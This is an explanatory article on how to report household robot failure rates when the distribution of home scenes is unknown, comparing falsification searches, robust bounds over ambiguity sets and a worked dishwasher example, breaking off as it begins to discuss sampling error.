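# Reporting robot failure rates in homes without a known base distribution: worst-case search, robust bounds and per-home estimates

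## What a robot's failure rate refers to, and why homes lack an agreed base distribution

A household robot's failure rate is the probability that an attempt at a task goes wrong, such as when a plate breaks, a towel stays half folded or a pan stays on a lit burner. Makers and researchers usually report the success rate instead, as one percentage based on test attempts in rooms and with objects that somebody chose. That choice matters little for an industrial arm that handles one part in one cell, because the arm will keep working in much the same conditions. But homes differ in layout, crockery, floors, pets and habits, and nobody has settled how often a robot will meet each combination. So even after a thousand attempts, it is unclear what a tester can truthfully tell a buyer or a regulator.

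### Policies, scenes and episodes

A robot's policy is the learned program that turns its sensor readings and instructions into movements. The scene is everything outside the policy that affects an attempt, including the room, the objects, the lighting, the friction between gripper and glass, and the people nearby. An episode is one attempt at one task in one scene, and the tester scores it as a success or a failure.

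Suppose, to begin with, that the scene settles the outcome, so that a policy run twice in the same scene does the same thing twice. Call F the set of scenes in which the policy fails. A tester can learn a good deal about F without knowing how common any of its scenes are. To get from F to a rate, the tester also needs a base distribution P, which is the probability distribution over the scenes that the robot will meet in use. Then

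failure rate = P(F),

the probability that a random scene from P lies in F.

Real policies are less tidy. Many of them generate movements partly by random sampling, and *Think Like a World Model, Act Like a VLA* (2026) reports that two runs of one saved policy can differ for this reason. Its simulator also drew images slightly differently on different graphics cards, so that even a fixed random seed did not guarantee the same result. The yes-or-no answer for each scene s therefore gives way to a number p(s), the probability that the policy fails there, and

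failure rate = the average of p(s) over scenes s from P.

This reduces to P(F) when every p(s) is 0 or 1. Some of the apparent randomness comes from describing the scene in too little detail. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, ran tens of thousands of simulated pick-and-place attempts and described each scene by at most eight parameters, such as friction and the object's mass. Kim attributes part of the remaining unpredictability to starting conditions and controller timing, which the parameters left out. Recording those as well would reduce the apparent randomness. But both formulas also depend on P, which a more detailed description of each scene does not provide.

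### One set of failures, two failure rates

A hypothetical grasp fails whenever the friction coefficient, a measure of how strongly two surfaces resist sliding, is below 0.2, and succeeds otherwise. The tester covers coefficients from 0.05 to 1.2, the range Kim used, so F is the range from 0.05 up to 0.2.

If the tester picks friction values uniformly, intervals of equal length get the same number of episodes, and the failure rate is 0.15 / 1.15, or 13%. If the tester picks them uniformly on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of friction gets the same number of episodes, and the failure rate is ln(4) / ln(24), or 44%. The policy is the same in both tests and fails at the same friction values. Both ways of sampling are valid, but neither is based on how friction varies in real kitchens. A robot has no single failure rate until someone states P, just as there is no single average height until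 someone names the population.

The same thing happens with real test data. In Kim's simulations, a scripted controller on a Franka Panda arm succeeded in 33.3% of 10,000 attempts spread over the whole parameter space. Kim then ran 10,000 more attempts in the region where successes and failures were both common, and the same controller succeeded in 63.9% of them. Kim also reports a combined rate of 48.6%, which depends on the two stages having had the same number of attempts. The combined data were used to fit a model of which conditions cause failure, and they suit that purpose well enough, but the 48.6% doesn't refer to the success rate in any workplace.

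Importance sampling is the standard way to estimate a failure rate under one distribution, P, using scenes drawn from another, Q. The tester chooses a Q that produces failures often, multiplies each failure by the weight P(s)/Q(s), and divides the total by the number of episodes. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) develops a version for failures so rare that plain sampling might need billions of simulations. The estimate is unbiased as long as Q gives some chance to every failure that P allows. In the friction example, a tester who had sampled uniformly could weight a failure at friction 0.1 by about 3.6 and one at 0.2 by about 1.8, and would get the logarithmic answer of 44%. However, computing the weights requires knowing P. Delecki and colleagues take the equivalent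 of P from real-world data or expert knowledge, but homes have no agreed P, so the tester can draw the samples but cannot weight them.

### Why nobody has the distribution for homes

Measurement might give the distribution of friction alone, but P also has to cover combinations of conditions, such as how often a wet glass, a dim kitchen and a child underfoot occur together. Eight parameters at ten levels each already give a hundred million combinations.

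The evidence that no agreed distribution exists is indirect. Research groups that build test homes each choose them in their own way. ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HomeLoop*, built 2,100 simulated homes from Swiss apartment plans. They started from 3,400 plans and dropped about 600, some because a doorway was blocked or the kitchen had no fridge. From the rest they picked for variety, each time favouring under-represented kinds of home and, within a kind, the plan least like those already chosen. This is a sensible way to cover many layouts, but it deliberately ignores how common each layout is, so rare ones are represented about as much as common ones. *LIVIN* (2026) instead reconstructs 30 lived-in homes, with 319 rooms and 12,808 objects placed where real households keep such things. Averages over the two collections would refer to different populations, and there is no third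 source to check either against.

A large collection does not guarantee a broad test, either. ElMallah and colleagues ran their main experiments, with six models, in one extra house that they had designed by hand. It had a single storey, ten indoor rooms and a garage. The best model's overall score of 61.9% comes from that house alone. They tested only one of the models in ten further homes.

Even a perfect census of dwellings would not determine P, because P concerns only the homes that a particular robot enters. Which homes those are depends on the robot's price, where the maker sells it, and who wants one. P also depends on how owners react to failures. An owner whose robot has broken two wine glasses may start washing the rest by hand, which removes those washing scenes from P. Logs from robots already sold would help, but they cover only existing customers, and future ones may live differently.

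### What a confidence interval covers

Statisticians have a well-established method for the uncertainty that comes from running few episodes. If episodes are independent and each has the same probability of failure, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. The usual exact 95% interval, named after Clopper and Pearson, runs from the failure rate at which a count at least as high as the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time to the rate at which a count at least as low would occur 2.5% of the time. Over many repetitions of the test, at least 95% of such intervals contain the true rate.

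When a policy completes n episodes without a failure, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of roughly 3/n on its failure rate. A policy with failure rate r has probability (1 − r)^n of completing n episodes without a failure. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients, to caution them against reading "no complications so far" as "no risk". Fifty episodes without a breakage give an upper bound of about 6%, and a thousand give about 0.3%.

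A bound on a robot's failure rate applies to the distribution that the test episodes came from. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) applied this point to robot policies that learn by copying human demonstrations. They replaced the Clopper–Pearson bound with one that is tighter for a small number of episodes. They also explained that the guarantee fails if the tester keeps running episodes until the results look good, or if conditions change during testing, for example because the sun sets.

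Vincent and colleagues say their bounds are "valid for the environment the samples were drawn from", and their hardware experiment shows how narrow that guarantee is. A robot had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, with nothing else on the table. With a second red object in view, it succeeded in 4 of 50 episodes. In another altered setting, without a second red object, it succeeded in 38 of 50. At 95% confidence, the same policy's success rate is at least 3.5% in the first setting and at least 64.1% in the second. Suppose a kitchen offered only these two settings. If a second red object were in view a tenth of the time, the observed rates would imply a failure rate of about 31%; if it were in view half the time, about 58%. Running more episodes in either setting would not show how often a second red object is in view in the buyer's kitchen.

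It is also hard to guess which changes matter. In their simulations, a lime-green can on a beige floor made one policy perform much worse, while a blue cube made little difference to another.

Later work has mostly made such tests more efficient. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) gives a procedure for comparing two policies that lets the tester stop as soon as the evidence suffices, without losing the guarantee. It needs up to 70% fewer episodes than standard fixed-size tests, but the tester still has to choose the scenes.

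### How papers report success in 2026

Many papers report a rate without an interval. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 papers on robots with multi-fingered hands and found that only 70 state how many trials a reported rate rests on. Among those that give a fixed number of real-robot trials per condition, the most common number is ten. Abuelsamen calculates that even 20 trials per condition are too few to statistically distinguish two policies whose success rates differ by 20 percentage points.

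In better-resourced work, the problem is in the averaging. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which is careful by the standards of the field, trains policies on up to 96 robots. It tests each policy 120 times per task on two robots not used in training, and gives a 95% interval for every task. The paper then averages five tasks into one failure rate of 2.67%, although arranging flowers failed 0.83% of the time and assembling a stool failed 6.67% of the time. This equal-weight average is the failure rate under a particular P, in which one job in five is assembling a stool. Based on the same results, a household that folded nine T-shirts for every stool it assembled would have a failure rate of about 2.2%.

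*Copper-Policy* (2026) reports an average score of 96.3 over 150 real trials, 50 each of folding a towel, placing a banana and stacking bowls. Five towel folds that left a visible crease or corner counted as half a success each, and the other tasks allowed no half marks. Counting those five as failures lowers the score to 94.7. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) does state its weighting, and averages the task success rates equally instead of pooling the episodes. The two methods give the same result here because every task has 20 episodes, but a reader who prefers other weights can see which ones to change.

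These averages are a fair way to rank policies on a shared set of tasks, which is what researchers need them for. They can mislead when they appear in a brochure or a safety file, because people will read them as forecasts for a home.

### The dishwasher test

An invented test will serve as the common example from here on. A robot unloads dishwashers. The tester takes it to 20 homes and runs 50 episodes in each, 1,000 in all, and scores an episode as a failure if the robot breaks something. It does so in 20 episodes, spread very unevenly:

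| Number of homes | Breakages in each | Breakages in total | Observed rate in each home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4% |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 10% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 20% |

The pooled failure rate is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%, with an exact binomial 95% interval of about 1.2% to 3.1%. These figures are calculated correctly, and most readers would expect to find them in a test report.

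The interval is still naive because it treats the 1,000 episodes as independent draws from P, when the 50 in any one home share a dishwasher, a set of plates and a kitchen floor. Abuelsamen argues similarly that when robots handle unfamiliar objects, the relevant sample size is the number of objects, however often the robot tries each one. By that reasoning, the tester has a sample of 20 homes, and one of them accounts for half the breakages.

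The 2% also depends on how the homes are weighted. Each home contributed 50 episodes, so each counts equally. If the household with ten breakages ran its dishwasher twice as often as the others, and nothing else changed, the rate per unloading across the same 20 homes would be 2.9%. P also depends on how the 20 homes were chosen, which the tester has not yet said. Volunteers with tidy kitchens would give a different P from a random draw of a city's addresses.

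Three testers could write quite different reports from the same table. One who uses falsification, the search for scenes in which a policy fails, would write that the robot broke something in 20 recorded episodes in six homes, describe the circumstances of each, and give no probability. One who prefers a robust bound would write that the breakage rate stays below a stated figure for every distribution in an ambiguity set, which is a stated set of distributions, any of which might be the true one. One who fits a hierarchical model would write that every home has its own breakage rate, and would estimate how much those rates differ between homes and the likely range for a new home's rate.

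## The case for reporting the failures found, without a probability

A tester who takes the falsification approach would give the dishwasher robot's maker 20 descriptions of cases in which the robot broke crockery, and no percentage. The main argument for this is that a reproducible failure is a fact about the robot. Anyone with the same policy and the same kind of glass can set up the scene again and see whether the glass breaks, and the result does not depend on how many households own such a glass. In the friction example, the failure rate depended on how the tester sampled, but the grasp failed at a friction of 0.1 regardless of the sampling.

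Engineers can also fix a failure once they know about it. If they learn that the gripper slips on wet stems, they can change its padding or train the policy on wet glasses. They can't tell what to change from a failure rate of 2%.

Defenders of the approach can also argue that a false probability is worse than none. A percentage based on a made-up distribution looks the same as one based on a measured distribution, and a buyer may plan around it. Without a percentage, the buyer at least knows that the frequency is missing. This argument is weaker than the other two because people who read 20 accounts of breakages will probably guess a frequency anyway, and their guess may be much too high.

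### Which tasks need a distribution

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three tasks. Let x be the scene, f(x) what happens when the robot acts in it, and ψ a safety property such as "nothing breaks". (In the survey, x is a sequence of disturbances, so it can also cover events during the episode, such as a child bumping into the robot.) The tasks are:

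- Falsification: find any x for which f(x) violates ψ.
- Most-likely failure analysis: among all x for which f(x) violates ψ, find the one with the highest p(x), where p is the probability density of scenes in use.
- Failure probability estimation: calculate the probability that f(x) violates ψ when x comes from p.

Only falsification works without p. The search for the most likely failure still needs relative likelihoods, even though it returns a scene and not a number. Doubling every p(x) would not change the answer, but the tester still has to judge whether a wet glass in a dim kitchen is more common than a chipped plate in a bright one. In the friction example, a uniform distribution makes all the failing values equally likely, whereas the logarithmic choice makes the density highest at 0.05, the lowest value tested.

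Adaptive stress testing, one of the methods in the survey, uses p to guide its search for failures. The search picks disturbances one step at a time. The reward for each step is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability under p, with a penalty if the episode ends without a failure, so the search favours common disturbances over rare ones. This works well when engineers have data or expert knowledge from which to build p. For homes, somebody would have to make p up, and a reader who sees "most likely failure" may not realise that.

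Corso and colleagues also explain which claims a single episode can refute. A safety property rules out a bad event, so one recording of that event refutes the property. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happen, and no recording alone can refute it, because the robot might still finish later. A tester therefore cannot falsify "the robot empties the dishwasher" without adding a time limit, say 20 minutes.

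### How a search works

To find out when the robot breaks glasses, the tester first chooses which scene parameters to vary, such as the shape of the glass, how wet it is, where it stands in the rack and how bright the kitchen is, and sets limits on each. The search cannot find failures outside these limits, but if the limits are too wide, it will find failures with glasses that nobody makes. Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, where they searched for object shapes that make policies fail. They moved a few chosen points on an object's surface, held others fixed and deformed the rest smoothly. In one version they also capped how far the points could move on average.

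Next, the tester needs a score for how close an episode came to failure, because pass-or-fail results can't guide the search until it finds a first failure. A common choice, which Corso and colleagues call robustness, is the safety margin at the worst moment of the episode. If grip force must stay below 10 newtons, an episode that peaks at 9.5 scores 0.5, and one that peaks at 12 scores −2. The search then looks for scenes with lower scores. If a rule combines several quantities, the one with the largest numbers can dominate the score, so the tester may have to rescale them.

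The search proposes scenes, the robot attempts the task in each, and the scores guide the next proposals until the budget runs out. One widely used method, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), draws a batch of scenes from a bell-shaped distribution, shifts and stretches that distribution towards the scenes with the worst scores, and draws again. Since many policies are partly random, it makes sense to run each scene several times. Goel and colleagues tested each shape in a batch of simulations with different starting positions.

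The tester should then check each apparent failure, because the fault may lie in the test. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) covers a robot-control system called AMP1 that failed 173 of 1,200 simulated episodes when it ran on Google's model Gemini 4 Argon. The benchmark was at fault in 121 of those failures. When AMP1 ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the benchmark was at fault in 135 of 206 failures. A search can also miss real failures if it relies on a faulty checker. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) describes a bottle-shaking task in which the automatic checker reports success once the robot has lifted the bottle 3 cm, even if the robot never shakes it.

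Finally, the tester groups similar failures, so that 50 slips on the same glass are not counted as 50 different problems. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) builds this grouping into the search. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The method sorts scenes into cells according to how the VLA represents them internally, then adds up the highest failure rate found in each cell. Another scene in the same cell raises the total only if its failure rate is higher than the cell's current maximum.

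### Random, diverse and guided searches

*FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of searching for failures in four VLAs. The simplest picks scenes at random. A diversity-only search tries to make each new scene as different as possible from those already tested, and a model-guided search also predicts which scenes will fail. The simulated task was to pick up one of seven objects, such as a carrot or a sponge, and the searches varied the object, its position and its orientation. Each search ran ten times, with 200 tests per run.

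Their diversity-only search generates a set of random candidates and runs the one whose nearest tested neighbour is farthest away. The guided versions begin in the same way. Once they have seen at least one success and one failure, they train a simple classifier on the results and retrain it after every test. One version ranks the candidates by distance and runs the first that the classifier expects to fail. Another gives each candidate the score

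α × (predicted probability of failure) + (1 − α) × (distance to the nearest tested scene, rescaled to between 0 and 1).

The weight α is the fraction of the budget already used, capped at 0.85. With a budget of 200 tests, the prediction counts for a quarter of the score after 50 tests and for 85% from test 170 onwards.

The share of tests that ended in failure was as follows, with the best guided version for each policy in the last column:

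| Policy | Random | Diversity only | Best guided version |
|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% |

On the first three policies, guidance found many more failures, while diversity alone added at most 1.5 percentage points. It is less clear how many new kinds of failure guidance found. For GR00T N1.6, the best guided search found about 131 failures per 200 tests, compared with 71 for random search. But the share of the workspace where failures occurred rose only from 78.2% to 83.0%, so many of the extra failures were probably close to ones random search would have found.

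The OpenVLA results provide little evidence about the quality of the search, because random scenes already made this policy fail 95.3% of the time and even a perfect search could have added only 4.7 points. Kanwal and colleagues conclude that testing such a weak policy doesn't require a sophisticated search. The other three policies provide better evidence, though it comes from one easy task in simulation.

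Kim's search aimed instead to map the boundary between success and failure. Kim divided the range of each continuous parameter into ten bins and kept those where the Franka arm had succeeded in 30% to 70% of first-stage attempts. Kim then sampled the arm's second 10,000 attempts from where the kept ranges overlapped. Almost a third of these attempts used heavy objects with low friction, where the success rate fell most steeply.

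From the combined results, Kim derived a formula for the friction at which the arm succeeds half the time, given the mass m of the object in kilograms:

friction = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m).

This gives 0.43 for an object of 0.1 kg and 0.82 for one of 1 kg, although Kim's text gives the second figure as 0.62. An engineer can use such a curve to decide which objects to keep away from the robot. The curve still depends partly on a base distribution, because it averages over the other six parameters in the proportions that Kim sampled.

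### Why 385 failures in 400 tests is not a failure rate

*VLAMotor* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested three VLAs on four simulated tasks, with 100 tests for each VLA on each task. Its tool ranks a pool of random scenes by how poorly the VLA's training data support its actions in them, then takes the highest-ranked scenes and removes near-duplicates. The three VLAs failed 1,108 of the 1,200 tests, and π0.5 alone failed 385 of 400.

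The 96% is the share of the search's tests that failed, not the policy's overall failure rate. It depends on the test budget and on how well the search picks scenes. Suppose a policy fails in 400 of a pool of 10,000 scenes, or 4%. A perfect search with a budget of 400 tests would pick exactly those scenes and report 400 failures out of 400. With a budget of 800, the same search would report 50%. Even the 4% would apply only to the pool, which somebody had to generate.

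Liao and colleagues call their figure a failure rate, but they add that a higher rate reflects a more effective search, not a worse policy. The usage is common. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) notes that the share of evaluations that fail is "sometimes called the failure rate". Kanwal and colleagues go further and write that GR00T N1.6's success rate "dropped from 64.4% to 34.7%", although only the choice of scenes had changed, not the policy.

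It is also unclear how many of the 385 failures for π0.5 are due to the search, because VLATest, an earlier tool that generates random scenes, does not support that policy. On the other two policies, VLATest produced 669 failures in 800 tests and VLAMotor produced 723, so random scenes were enough to produce most of that number.

Each failure on a list is real however long the search took, but the number of failures depends on how hard the tester looked. A maker who stops after 50 tests will have a shorter list than one who runs 5,000, and may look safer for it, so the count does not measure safety. If the tester discloses the search method and budget, readers can at least judge whether a list is short because the search was short. Counts can also help compare two policies, provided that the tester uses the same search method and budget for both and groups duplicates in the same way.

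### Whether the scenes could occur in a home

A more serious worry is that a search may find scenes that never occur. Kim, for instance, varied mass and size independently, although larger objects tend to be heavier. Simulators also introduce errors. Kim trained a version of GR00T N1.6 that succeeded in 97.65% of episodes in one simulator but failed all 68 scenarios in another, while a scripted controller completed all 68. Kim attributes this to differences in rendering, physics and objects between the simulators. Searching makes the problem worse because it selects scenes with bad results, some of which are bad only because the simulator is wrong.

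One remedy is to build better simulations. *SimFoundry* (2026) builds simulated scenes from video of real ones, and across seven tasks and five kinds of policy its simulated results had an average correlation of 0.911 with real results. However, a high correlation between success rates does not guarantee that any particular failure in simulation would also happen in reality.

Repeating the failure on a physical robot is more convincing. Goel and colleagues 3D-printed two altered plugs that had often made a policy fail in simulation, and ran 40 physical trials with each. The policy inserted the original plug 90% of the time, but the altered ones only 22.5% and 55% of the time, compared with 25% and 45% in simulation. The researchers also printed an altered mustard bottle and an altered screwdriver, and ran 20 trials per shape. Grasping success fell from 80% to 30% for the bottle and from 90%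 to 35% for the screwdriver.

The hardware result in *VLAMotor* is harder to interpret. Liao and colleagues set up 80 generated scenes for a real arm, and π0.5 failed in all of them. They did not test it in ordinary scenes with the same arm, so the policy may have been unable to control that setup at all.

In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures without a simulator. They took photographs from a robot's cameras and used an image-editing model to change one factor at a time, such as the lighting or the colour of the table. They flagged an edited image as an anomaly if its distance from ordinary images in the policy's internal representation exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold so that the share of ordinary images flagged roughly matched the policy's known failure rate in ordinary conditions, about 35%. For each changed condition,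 they used the share of edited images flagged as the predicted failure rate.

Majumdar and colleagues checked twelve conditions with more than 500 trials on real hardware. The predicted success rates were off by 10 percentage points on average for one policy and 19 for the other. The trials also showed that intuition can be a poor guide to which changes matter. Raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made little difference. The method misses anything that a camera cannot see, such as a heavier object that looks the same. Each prediction applies to one changed condition, and they do not assume that anyone knows the distribution of ordinary scenes or how often tables differ in height.

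To answer the worry about unreal scenes, defenders of falsification need to show only that a scene can happen, not how common it is. For a wet glass in a dishwasher, they can buy the glass, run the dishwasher and put the robot in front of it. Some of the failures they find will still be very rare in practice, and a list without probabilities doesn't show which ones.

### Whether finding failures helps to fix them

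Goel and colleagues trained the plug-inserting policy further on each altered shape. On the real robot, success rose from 22.5% to 90% with one shape and from 55% to 82.5% with the other, and the retrained policies could still insert the original plug. They tested each policy only on the original plug and the altered shape it was trained on, so the trials do not show whether training on one altered shape improves success with others.

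Majumdar and colleagues have some evidence that repairing a policy for some conditions can also improve it in others. They collected about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predicted performance, and retrained one policy on the old and new data together. Its success rate rose two- to sevenfold in those conditions. It also rose two- to fivefold under other lighting and table colours, for which they had collected no new demonstrations.

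Liao and colleagues used a language-model agent to correct failed movements in simulation, then trained the policies on the corrected movements. Passes rose from 92 to 683 out of 1,200, but the 683 came from newly generated tests, so easier scenes could explain part of the gain. Running the old and new policies on the same tests would settle this. They did so on hardware, where the retrained π0.5 succeeded in 46 of the 80 scenes that the original had failed.

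### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no failures may have missed some. According to *Part-X* (2021), search methods cannot guarantee that there are no failures when the search budget runs out, which prevents their use in certification. The paper's method adds a statistical estimate of the probability that failures exist and of where they may be.

Corso and colleagues describe ways to measure how well the tests cover the scene space. One is dispersion, the radius of the largest ball in the scene space that contains no tested scene. If every region of failures is assumed to contain a ball larger than this, a search that finds no failures rules them out, because at least one test would have landed in any such region. For example, if friction is the only parameter and the tests are 0.01 apart, at least one will land in any failing interval wider than 0.01. But with eight parameters,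 a grid of 10,000 scenes has only about three levels per parameter, so large regions of failures could lie between the tests.

The argument also assumes that the policy always fails in a failing scene. If it fails there only 20% of the time, the tester needs 14 runs in that scene for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

When a search finds no failures, the tester can apply the rule of three only if the search was purely random, because a guided search chooses scenes based on earlier results. Finding no failures in a guided search is still some evidence in the policy's favor if the same search, with the same budget, has found many failures in similar policies. The tester can check whether the search can find failures by running it on an older version of the policy with a known fault.

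### What the tester can write

Suppose that eight of the ten breakages in the worst home of the dishwasher test involved wet wine glasses in the upper rack. The tester builds a copy of that kitchen in a laboratory, and the robot breaks 12 of 30 wet glasses and none of 30 dry ones. The tester then searches a further 400 scenes for related failures and finds no other kind. The report could read:

> This version of the policy can break wet wine glasses when it unloads the upper rack. In a copy of one test kitchen, it broke 12 of 30 wet glasses and none of 30 dry ones. We first saw the problem during 1,000 episodes in 20 homes. We then ran a guided search of 400 scenes, varying only the lighting and the shape, wetness and position of the glass, within the ranges listed in the annex. The breakages left sharp fragments in the rack but injured nobody. The glasses and the dishwasher are ordinary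 shop models, and a normal washing cycle had left the glasses wet. We do not know how often this situation arises in homes, and there may be failures we did not find.

The opening sentence is the strongest claim that falsification supports, and the rest lets a reader judge it. The scene space and the budget show where the tester looked and how hard. Without the severity, a chipped mug would count the same as a shard in a child's bowl. The sentence about shop models is the realism check. A tester who has not finished that check should say so in the report, as *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) does. All 8,000 simulated cases in that benchmark passed automatic checks for properties such as stability and visibility, but the paper states that the human review is incomplete and that the automatic checks do not show that the scenes look natural to people.

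The statement does contain a rate, 12 out of 30, with an exact 95% interval of about 23% to 59%. This rate needs no distribution over homes because it describes repeated attempts in a single scene. A buyer would have to know how often the robot will encounter wet wine glasses in the upper rack to convert the rate into broken glasses per year. The maker can act on the statement without that information, and the tester can repeat the same 60 trials on the next version of the policy.

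## The case for a bound over a set of plausible distributions

Nobody knows the base distribution P, which is how often a robot will meet each scene in homes, but some facts about homes are known. Most dishwashers hold more plates than wine glasses, few kitchens are completely dark, and hardly any household washes only crystal. To get a robust bound, a tester uses such knowledge to define a set of plausible distributions, called an ambiguity set, and reports the highest failure rate under any of them.

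Suppose again that the ice-pouring robot works in a kitchen that has only the two altered settings from its test, and that a second red object is in view at most a fifth of the time. In the test, the robot failed in 92% of episodes with that object and 24% without it, so its failure rate in this kitchen is at most 0.2 × 92% + 0.8 × 24%, or about 38%. The tester can report this bound without knowing whether the object is in view 3% or 17% of the time.

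In general, if U is the ambiguity set and F the set of failing scenes,

robust bound = the supremum of Q(F) over all distributions Q in U,

where the supremum is the smallest number that no Q(F) exceeds.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) surveys the mathematics of such sets, which comes largely from operations research. It places the approach between two older ones. One assumes a single known distribution, which is often unrealistic, and its results can change a lot if that distribution is slightly wrong. The other ignores probability and plans for the worst single scene, which is often too cautious. For a dishwasher robot, that scene might be a wet glass that it drops every time, so the bound on the failure rate would be 100% for nearly any robot.

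Kuhn and colleagues also connect the approach to how people choose. In Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiment, people can bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls or on one with an unknown mix, and many prefer the known urn even when the unknown one offers equal or better odds. This is some reason to think buyers would want a worst-case figure. It doesn't show that they should act on it, since a very cautious buyer may turn down a robot that would have worked well.

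A better argument is that if the true distribution is in the set, the true failure rate cannot exceed the bound. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) gives a version of this guarantee for sets built from data. If a procedure produces sets that contain the true distribution at least 95% of the time, the worst case over the set is a valid bound at least 95% of the time. By contrast, with a large sample, the true failure rate is higher than a plain estimate about half the time, even when the test conditions match those in use.

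### Four ways to limit the distance from a centre

Most ambiguity sets in current use contain every distribution within some radius of a centre, which is a reference distribution such as the one the test episodes came from. The bound depends on how the tester measures distance. For four common measures, the tester can calculate it from just the radius and the centre's failure rate, p.

**Total variation.** The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under the two. Failure is an event, so if the distance is at most d, the failure rate is at most

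p + d.

The failure rate reaches p + d when weight d moves from scenes where the robot succeeds to scenes where it fails. If p + d is greater than 1, the bound is 1.

**Density ratio.** Here no kind of scene may be more than k times as common as under the centre. Then failing scenes together can be at most k times as common, so the bound is

kp,

again with a cap at 1. Simeone explains that this kind of set gives the average outcome in the worst 1/k of cases, a quantity that financiers call conditional value-at-risk. With k = 5 and a failure rate of 2%, the worst fifth of cases contains every failure, and the failures make up a tenth of it.

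**Chi-squared divergence.** For each scene, take the ratio of its probability under Q to its probability under the centre, subtract 1 and square the result. The chi-squared divergence is the average of these squares over scenes from the centre. If it is at most r, the bound is

p + √(r p (1 − p)).

**Kullback–Leibler divergence.** This is the average, over scenes from Q, of the natural logarithm of the same ratio. If it is at most r, the bound is the largest q that satisfies

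q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ r.

The left-hand side is the divergence between two distributions over two outcomes, failure and success. There is no simple formula for q, but a computer finds it at once.

A set of distributions over millions of scenes reduces to a formula about two outcomes because only the split of probability between F and the other scenes matters. If Q has a failure rate of q, its divergence is smallest when it multiplies the probability of every failing scene by q/p and that of every other scene by (1 − q)/(1 − p). Q could also make wet glasses more common relative to chipped plates, but if the robot breaks both, this uses up part of the radius without raising the failure rate. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is exactly the two-outcome divergence plus a nonnegative amount for any rearrangement within F and another for any rearrangement among the other scenes.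 The worst distribution therefore keeps the relative probabilities within each group unchanged.

The same reasoning gives the chi-squared formula. With the two multipliers above, the divergence is (q − p)² / (p(1 − p)), and setting this equal to r and solving for q gives the bound. The formula holds until the bound reaches 1, at r = (1 − p)/p, and the bound stays at 1 for any larger r. The Kullback–Leibler bound reaches 1 at r = ln(1/p). At p = 2%, these limits are 49 and about 3.9, far above any radius a tester would be likely to state.

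These formulas assume that the scene determines the outcome. If the policy is partly random, each formula still gives a valid upper bound, as long as the policy's chance of failing in a given scene stays the same. But the bound may be higher than necessary, because a distribution that gives more weight to a scene's failures must also give more weight to its successes.

### The dishwasher test

The dishwasher robot broke something in 20 of 1,000 episodes. We treat the test's mix of scenes as the centre of the set of plausible distributions, and assume for now that the robot's failure rate on that mix is exactly 2%.

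| Ambiguity set | Size | Formula | Bound if p = 2% | Bound if p = 2.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | d = 0.05 | p + d | 7.0% | 7.9% |
| Density ratio | k = 5 | kp | 10.0% | 14.5% |
| Chi-squared | r = 0.1 | p + √(r p (1 − p)) | 6.4% | 8.2% |
| Kullback–Leibler | r = 0.1 | largest q within the limit | 10.9% | 13.0% |

The four sizes are illustrative and measure different things, so the table is not a ranking of the methods. Even the two sets with r = 0.1 differ substantially. Any distribution with a chi-squared divergence of 0.1 or less also has a Kullback–Leibler divergence below 0.1, but the reverse is not true, so the Kullback–Leibler set is larger and its bound is at least as high.

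Some ways of stating the set's size are easier to explain to a buyer than others. Someone who knows kitchens could dispute the claim that nothing is more than five times as common in homes as in our test, but few people could say whether a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.1 is large or small for kitchens.

The order of the two distributions also matters because, as Kuhn and colleagues point out, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is not symmetric. Swapping the centre and Q gives a different set, and with the same p and r the bound becomes about 15.1% instead of 10.9%. A report that states only "Kullback–Leibler radius 0.1" is incomplete because it leaves out the order.

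A robust bound can also work as a stricter requirement on the centre. Kuhn and colleagues cite a result that limiting the probability of failure across a whole Kullback–Leibler set is equivalent to setting a tighter limit under the centre alone. If a purchaser demanded a failure rate of at most 5% everywhere within a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.1, the robot would need a failure rate of at most about 0.27% under the centre. With the density-ratio set, it would need a rate of at most 1%. With total variation and d = 0.05, it would need a rate of zero, because the radius equals the 5% limit.

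### Adding the sampling error

The tester doesn't know that p is exactly 2%, because 1,000 episodes give only an estimate. An ambiguity set centred on the distribution that generated the episodes does not automatically cover the error in this estimate, so the tester needs a separate step to account for it.

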